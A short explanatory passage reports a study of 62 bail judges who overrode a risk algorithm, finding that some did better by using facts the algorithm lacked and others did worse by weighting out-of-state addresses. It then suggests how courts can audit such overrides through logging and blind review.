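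In a study of 62 bail judges by Angelova and colleagues, a minority did better than the algorithm, apparently because they used relevant facts it did not have, such as aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although such addresses barely predicted misconduct. A court can tell whether a reviewer does better or worse than its software if it logs which group and side each override affected and has a second lawyer check a sample blind.
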